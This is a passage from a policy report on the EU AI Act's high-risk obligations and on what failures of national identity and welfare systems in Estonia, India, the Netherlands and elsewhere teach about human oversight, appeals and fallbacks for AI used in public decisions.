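The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as deciding on welfare benefits. Responsibility falls mainly on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

If a city council buys AI software to assess applications for social housing, the council is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities, and register its use of the software in an EU database. It must also tell applicants that the software is used in decisions about them. According to *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a guide by the law firm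 Steptoe, the council must stop using the software if it finds a serious risk.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious injuries, but also breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the software unlawfully discriminated against disabled applicants, that could count as a serious incident even if nobody was physically hurt.

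Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess how most high-risk AI systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. According to Taylor Wessing, the assessment covers how and how often the organisation will use the system, who it will affect, the specific risks, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The organisation must update the assessment when any of this changes. Kenyan courts twice stopped an identity scheme because the government had not done a similar assessment.

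Finally, a person who receives a harmful decision can ask the council for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The article does not require the council to correct anything and sets no deadline for a reply. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must help people challenge decisions. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

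The effect of the duty of oversight depends on what regulators accept as proof. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often think an organisational chart is enough. It says the evidence should include a named reviewer, the reviewer's power to decide, what triggers an intervention and a record of what happened. The duty does not set a minimum time for each case, so reviews as hurried as those in West Bengal might still appear to satisfy it.

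### Benefits are covered and most identity checks are not

In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, which cover these categories. According to the draft, the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

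Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the benefits category covers even software that only checks eligibility and leaves the decision to an official. It also covers software that flags applications for possible fraud, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment even when a human takes over. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the category. A chatbot that advises an official on the law in a particular case is high-risk, while one that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age can be exempt.

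By these standards, an assistant like Diia.AI would probably not be high-risk if it only issued certificates, but it would be if it judged who qualified for a benefit. The draft also assesses AI agents by what their linked steps do together, so a government could not avoid the rules by dividing one benefit decision among several agents. The benefits category does not cover a citizen's own agent that only helps her apply, because she isn't using it on behalf of a public authority.

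The Act treats identity checks much more lightly. Its biometric category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, according to the text in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The Act's reasoning is that such checks probably have little effect on people's rights compared with cameras that pick strangers out of a crowd. That is fair for unlocking a phone or passing through an airport gate where an officer can check the passport instead, but much less convincing where a failed match means someone gets no food and nobody at the counter can override it.

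None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Duties to be open about the use of AI have applied since August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

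The amendment also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. But it gave deployers a legal basis to process sensitive data, such as religion or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An authority could use such data to check whether its software treats one religious group worse than another. In West Bengal, journalists had to work this out from voters' names.

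### A face check and a flagging system under the Act

If an EU country copied India's face check for nutrition rations, the biometric exclusion would probably apply, because the check compares a woman's face with an earlier photograph only to confirm her identity. But the Commission's draft describes such checks narrowly, as comparisons with data on a card or phone, or in a database that only the person can unlock, and a central store of photographs does not fit that description. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the biometric category would not cover the check, because it applies to identification without the person's active involvement, and the woman takes part by looking into a phone and blinking.

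A lawyer for the woman could argue instead that the system falls under the benefits category. If the app releases food only after a match, the software in effect decides whether she gets the benefit, and under the draft, components that jointly influence a decision count as one system. The government would reply that the check only establishes who she is, and that other software or officials decide what she is entitled to. Her argument is better than the government's where staff cannot get around a failed match, but no court has settled the question. If she lost, the government would still have to follow data protection law but would have none of the high-risk duties.

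A system like the one that flagged voters in West Bengal would probably not be high-risk either. The election category covers systems meant to influence the result or how people vote, and an electoral commission would say that it only wanted an accurate roll. A system that only applies fixed rules may not even meet the Act's definition of AI, and the draft gives the example of a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring, which does not. But if an authority used learned models to read names on old pension records, and then flagged people whose details did not match, the system would almost certainly be high-risk.

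The table shows which duties would have produced the information that was missing in India, assuming that both the face check and the flagging system count as high-risk.

| Missing information | Duty that would have produced it |
|---|---|
| Who makes the face-matching software | Registration in the EU database |
| How often it rejects the right person | The provider's duty to state the system's accuracy in its instructions |
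| Whether pregnant women are at particular risk | The assessment of effects on fundamental rights |
| How many matches failed each month | Logs |
| Which test flagged each voter | Logs, and the right to an explanation |
| Whether the software flagged one religious group more often | The rights assessment, with bias testing |
| Whether officials could realistically review each case | Human oversight, if regulators ask for evidence |

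The rights assessment would have been the most useful, because it comes before the first use. It would have required the ministry to consider pregnant women before making the face check compulsory, and the electoral commission to consider families whose names have several common spellings. The assessment's value would have depended on whether officials tested the software on those groups or only listed them as a risk.

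The logs would not record whether a woman whose match failed got her food anyway, and they would leave out women who had stopped coming. The duty to monitor the system does not clearly require a ministry to collect this information.

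## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they apply to AI

The table compares the ten cases. Some cells don't apply, mostly because an outage is not a decision that anyone can appeal.

| Case | Who found the problem | First warning to public notice | Fallback | Route of appeal | State's power over the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, card flaw, 2017 | Czech researchers | Seven months, but six days once the state knew | Mobile-ID, then remote repair | Does not apply; holders could renew | Contract penalties after the event |
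| India, fingerprint checks in Jharkhand, 2016–17 | Economists who surveyed households | Unclear; no official count of people refused | Text-message code, for people with a phone | Complaint channels that few people used | Penalties on paper, none paid for poor accuracy |
| India, face checks for nutrition rations, 2025–26 | Workers, mothers and reporters | Unclear; no official count of people refused | Someone else may collect; workers say they cannot override | A helpline unknown to the mothers Decode interviewed | Unknown; the ministry has not named the matcher's maker |
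| India, voter flags in West Bengal, 2025–26 | Voters and reporters | Weeks for many voters; some say they got no notice | None for the April election | Hearing, then tribunal | Unknown; the Commission has not named its tools |
| Netherlands, DigiD's operator, 2025–26 | The supplier, by planning a sale | Eight months | No second operator; 6 to 12 months to switch | Three citizens sued over the contract and lost | Could block the buyer but not replace the operator |
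| Kenya, Huduma Namba, 2019–21 | Human rights groups, before full use | Does not apply | Existing identity cards | High Court petition | Software apparently the state's own |
| Nigeria, new core system, from 2025 | Users and critics of the old system | No timetable for the move | Not announced | The identity commission | Free to change the code, but one contractor for the move |
| Ukraine, registers, 2024 | Obvious at once | Does not apply | Paper for births, none for property sales | Does not apply | A state enterprise ran the registers |
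| South Korea, data centre fire, 2025 | Obvious at once | Does not apply | Plastic cards and driving licences | Does not apply | The state ran the centre itself |
| Britain, benefits department, 2026 | The department | Overnight | Phone lines and jobcentres | Backdating, except for three disability benefits | Suppliers' role not public |

### Oversight

The operators in Ukraine, South Korea and Britain knew about their outages at once, because a stopped service is obvious to the people who run it. A wrongful refusal is much harder for operators to see because it leaves the same record as a correct one. When a machine in a ration shop rejects a fingerprint, the log shows one failed match, whether the customer was an impostor or a widow with worn hands. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the system, such as from a visit to the widow's home.

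The outsiders who found faults all had evidence of this kind. The Czech researchers closely inspected a large number of keys they had exported from the manufacturer's smart cards, according to *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361* (2017), a notice from CRoCS, their laboratory at Masaryk University. Parsovs compared public certificates, and the economists in Jharkhand interviewed families. An operator can make this work very laborious without forbidding it. Alt News had to digitise 1,568 files to study six of West Bengal's 294 constituencies. At that rate, covering the whole state would have meant digitising about 77,000.

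Operators mostly published usage figures. UIDAI counts identity checks, India's nutrition ministry counts people who have matched their photograph at least once, and Ukraine's digital ministry counts the certificates that Diia.AI has issued. All three numbers could rise even if the number of entitled people who received nothing doubled. Operators have one good reason to withhold error figures, which is that a published false acceptance rate helps fraudsters judge their chances. A count of genuine people turned away would help fraudsters much less.

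A court can sometimes get such figures quickly. India's Supreme Court had to order the Election Commission to supply data on the West Bengal appeals (Roy, *Supreme Court asks ECI for data on appeals decided by appellate tribunals*). Jain reported on 18 September that the Commission still had not separated appeals by deleted voters from challenges to people on the roll (2026, *37 Lakh Appeals Pending; Less Than 3% Disposed By Appellate Tribunals*). Three days later, Jain reported the split in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*. Without it, the court could hardly have decided in November to put deleted voters' appeals first.

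Overseeing a supplier also requires penalties large enough to change its behaviour. Estonia's police board sought about €300,000 from Gemalto for failing to report the chip flaw, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. That is 40 cents for each of the 750,000 affected cards, much less than a replacement costs.

### Contestability

An appeal helps only if the person learns of the decision and the reason for it, gets a hearing from somebody with time to consider the case, and wins before the loss becomes permanent. Suppose that proper notice, usable reasons, a real hearing and a timely answer each reach 80% of wrongly refused people. If these are independent, only 41% of people get all four. If the same people miss out each time, 80% get all four, but the other 20% never get a remedy. The second pattern is probably closer to reality, since somebody who cannot read the notice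 cannot read the reasons either.

One case in West Bengal shows how much reasons can matter. Motab Shaikh, a Congress party candidate, found his name missing from the roll, and the Supreme Court told the appeal tribunal to decide his case urgently. The tribunal restored him on 5 April. *'ECI Could Not Furnish Reasons'* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the Commission could not supply reasons for the deletion. Ordinary voters had no such order speeding up their appeals, and the tribunals did not begin regular hearings until 13 April.

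Capacity was the larger problem. About 700 judicial officers examined more than 6 million cases, according to The Pioneer's *West Bengal Tribunals clear 0.26% of 25 lakh voter appeals*. That is about 8,600 cases each. Even if they had all started on 20 February, when the Supreme Court ordered their involvement, and worked every day until the roll froze on 9 April, each would have had to decide about 180 cases a day, or one every three minutes or less in an eight-hour day. By around the time of the election, the tribunals hearing appeals against these decisions had cleared 1,607 voters, about one for every 1,700 people deleted.

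One mistake can also require several appeals. Some people removed from the voter rolls said they had lost their food rations too, but the Supreme Court told them to take that complaint to the Calcutta High Court. Someone who regained the vote might still have needed a separate appeal to regain their rations.

In Kenya, organisations challenged the whole scheme before most people had to depend on it. Such a challenge protects people who would never appeal on their own, but does little for someone the system has already refused. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that work on human oversight of AI has concentrated on whether officials exercise sound judgement and neglected whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. A right of appeal works only if the reviewer is competent and the person affected can reach them.

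### Emergency response

Authorities acted quickly when people already had another way to get what they needed. Britain's benefits department could take its websites offline within a day because payments continued without them, while Estonia waited two months because too few people had Mobile-ID. The Dutch government extended its contract with Solvinity while still deciding whether to allow the company's sale, because nobody else could be ready to run DigiD by August.

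A legal duty to keep a service running does not create an alternative to use if it fails. Estonian law has classed digital identification and signing as vital services since 2017, alongside electricity supply and national roads, according to *Assessment of the eID Ecosystem* (Bejussova, 2022). Officials still had to improvise when the card flaw emerged that year.

The alternative must also be free of the fault that disabled the main route. A backup AI model may not be, even if it comes from a different company, because the two companies may have trained their models on much of the same data. The second model may then wrongly refuse many of the same people as the first.

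### The testbed argument

The case for using national identity systems as a testbed for AI oversight has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Identity systems resemble AI systems that make or shape public decisions. Both make more decisions than staff can review, depend on private suppliers, control access to essential services, and make errors that the operator does not see.
2. Journalists, auditors, courts and researchers have documented the failures of identity systems well.
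3. Those failures came from the features the two kinds of system share.
4. Therefore, the lessons of those failures apply to AI.

Published work supports parts of the first premise. *The Right to AI* (2025) treats AI as societal infrastructure comparable to utilities, but says AI differs from urban infrastructure in its opacity and in how it changes over time. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that public agencies' dependence on vendor-controlled systems is hard to reverse, which matches the Dutch experience with DigiD.

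Large AI systems resemble national identity systems in scale. If officials spent one minute on each of the 100 million checks UIDAI handles daily, the work would take more than 200,000 people. No agency could review a national AI system case by case. But a council that uses software for 50 housing applications a month could check every one, so it has less to learn from UIDAI's problems.

Private suppliers matter in both fields, but they did not cause all the failures. The South Korean government ran its own data centre and left its systems without standby machines. The Election Commission chose the rule that flagged families with more than six linked voters. A government that built its own AI model could still make mistakes like these. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a split in responsibility in which developers shape systems they may no longer control and public bodies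 govern systems they may not fully understand. This description fits several of the cases.

The comparison with essential services covers only some uses of AI. Unlike a chatbot that drafts letters, which many people can ignore, software that decides whether to pay a benefit is unavoidable for the claimant. The lessons therefore apply best to AI that makes decisions about money, food, votes or official documents.

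Errors that the operator does not see may be an even bigger problem with AI. A home visit can usually settle whether a woman at a ration shop is the person on the card. But if a bank refuses a loan because a model predicts that the applicant will not repay it, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Household surveys like those in Jharkhand could show who lost out, but not which refusals were mistaken. To check such decisions, an authority would have to grant some applications that the model would refuse and see what happens, or have experts judge a sample without seeing the model's answer.

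The third premise, that shared features caused the failures, is the one most likely to go unstated. It holds for the missing error figures, the hurried reviews and the lack of alternatives, none of which depended on cryptography or fingerprints. But it doesn't hold for the Estonian repair, which worked because the chip happened to support a second algorithm. The argument therefore supports applying lessons about institutions to AI, but is little help in repairing a faulty model.

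### Why a faulty model is harder to repair than a chip

Every vulnerable Estonian card had the same fault. The state could identify the cards by their chip and date of issue, and one software update repaired them all. A learned model's errors are spread over many cases that may have nothing obvious in common, and nobody can list the people they will affect.

Replacing the model also changes which people its errors affect. Suppose the old model gets 20,000 of a million cases wrong and the new one gets 15,000 wrong. If 10,000 of the errors are the same, the new model gets 5,000 cases wrong that the old one got right. The people in those cases have no reason to expect trouble, because nothing in their lives has changed. An authority that publishes only the average error rate will report an improvement while they lose their payments. It needs to find the cases in which the two models disagree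 and have someone check them before the switch.

India's nutrition programme is closer to AI than the cases involving chips are, because face matching typically relies on a learned model, and a new matcher could reject women whom the old one accepted.

A learned model's decision may also come without a usable reason. West Bengal's rules could produce a reason such as "your father's name does not match", which a voter could answer with a document. A model that combines hundreds of features into a score may leave a person no single fact to dispute, and an explanation that another program generates afterwards may not describe what the model did. Even a readable reason was not enough for Md Nehal Uddin Anwer in West Bengal, who answered his and still lost his vote. A person who cannot get a reason could instead have the right to a fresh decision by somebody who has not seen the model's output.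 Shaikh's case suggests another rule that would suit AI well, which is that a decision should be cancelled if the authority cannot justify it.

Finally, switching a model off may leave too few people to do its work. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers who each decide 10 claims a day. It gives 80% of the claims to an AI system and keeps 200 caseworkers. If a fault forces it to stop the system, the remaining staff can decide only 2,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day. After about a month it would exceed 160,000, and the agency could not quickly hire and train enough people to clear it. Officials would therefore be tempted to leave a faulty system running. Logius was in a similar position with DigiD, because it did not have the staff to take over from Solvinity.

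An agency can reduce this risk by having people decide a random share of cases without the model's help. This keeps their skills in use and lets the agency measure how often the model disagrees with them. It costs money, and a small share would keep too few experienced staff to replace the model in an emergency, but those staff could train others.

### How well people correct automated decisions

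Lawmakers often respond to these problems by requiring human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes one of the closest published comparisons between digital identity and AI. It treats the handling of exceptions in India's Aadhaar judgment and the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act as versions of the same safeguard, and argues that the important issue is what conditions the reviewer must meet for it to work.

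Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested reviewers in a randomised experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's work marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some pieces of work and 2 for others. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had. When the mark was too low, teachers who read that it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark. The AI label widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

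An unduly harsh mark is like a wrongful refusal of benefits, which is the error a claimant would most want a reviewer to correct. But the effect was modest. Even with the AI label, the teachers' marks were on average about half as far from the fair mark as the original mark was. The teachers reviewed one exercise, with the correct answers in front of them, so the experiment is a poor guide to how somebody signing thousands of notices a day would behave.

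*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system optimised for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, and those who saw the biased advice made choices that disadvantaged women and Italians. In interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study in which the choices of 528 people screening job candidates also mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI advice, even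 when the bias was moderate.

Better displays of an AI agent's work do not always help people check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people who checked the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when they read the usual list of the agent's steps. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed. Under Estonia's plan to let agents act within limits that their owners set, an owner who checks a summary of what the agent did may likewise feel surer without catching more mistakes.

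Other studies found that people and software worked well together. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection staff decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Without an algorithm's help, they selected reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about other children. The disparity was smaller when they used the algorithm. It was also smaller than the estimated disparity if the algorithm had made every decision alone, which was not tried.

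*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps reviewers check cases in which a court may rule against somebody who has not responded, often over a debt. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt balance. The assistant cited the documents behind its answers, which probably explains much of the improvement, because reviewers could look at the document instead of deciding whether to trust a score.

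*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, found similarly mixed results. In one trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Another study found that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked. A third found that race predicted when judges departed from the advice, so some overrides may have added bias. The override rate, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of good oversight.

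These results suggest that reviewers help when they have information the software lacks, time to use it and the authority to act on it. In India, booth officers and Anganwadi workers knew the people involved but could not safely act on what they knew, while registration officers had the authority to act but only seconds to spend on each notice.

Reviewers also cannot correct cases they never see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged every error it could detect and staff reviewed only its flags, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When the AI caught only 60% of those errors but staff also did ordinary reviews, 25 did. Ordinary reviews can find kinds of error that the AI cannot detect. The simulation used assumed rates, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the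 numbers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) likewise concludes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, but it was a small experiment with one model and did not test the reviewers themselves.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's, and give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Managers can limit the workload and audit a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed. Such audits would have been especially useful in West Bengal, where officers who agreed with the software did not have to explain why. Telling reviewers about errors may also help, which is another reason for operators to publish error rates. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received information about errors later reported noticing some, compared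 with 81.6% of the others.

### Objections to the comparison

Most of these failures are known because a court, a newspaper or a researcher was free to expose them. RIA listed ten other places where identity documents used chips with the Estonian flaw, including Brazil, Italy, Malaysia and Taiwan. Much less is public about most of them than about Estonia. IT Pro reported that Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, complained that other countries were staying silent. The cases therefore cannot show which countries have the worst systems or how often identity systems fail.

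The same bias affects the finding that outsiders discovered most of the hidden faults. When an operator finds a fault and quietly repairs it, as Estonia's authorities did in 2012, no case study follows, so insiders may find many more faults than the table lists. But the cases still show how a fault can escape an operator's notice, and countries without a free press are unlikely to be better at correcting wrongful refusals.

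A list of failures also leaves out the benefits. Valtna-Dvořák cites the Estonian government's claim that its digital services save about 2% of GDP a year, and Andhra Pradesh's smart cards left recipients better off. Older methods failed people too. Some Jharkhand households already received no grain before the machines arrived, and the child protection staff who worked without an algorithm had the widest racial gap. Anyone deciding whether to adopt an AI system needs to compare it with what it would replace. The cases are more useful for deciding what safeguards the system needs, because even one with large benefits needs a remedy for the people it wrongly refuses, and those benefits help pay for that remedy.

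The West Bengal software may not have been AI, because fixed rules flagged the voters. The case is therefore weak evidence about models that change between versions or cannot give reasons. It is still good evidence about human review, because an official with seven seconds per notice cannot check a rule's output any better than a model's. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise covers automated systems whether or not they use AI. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.
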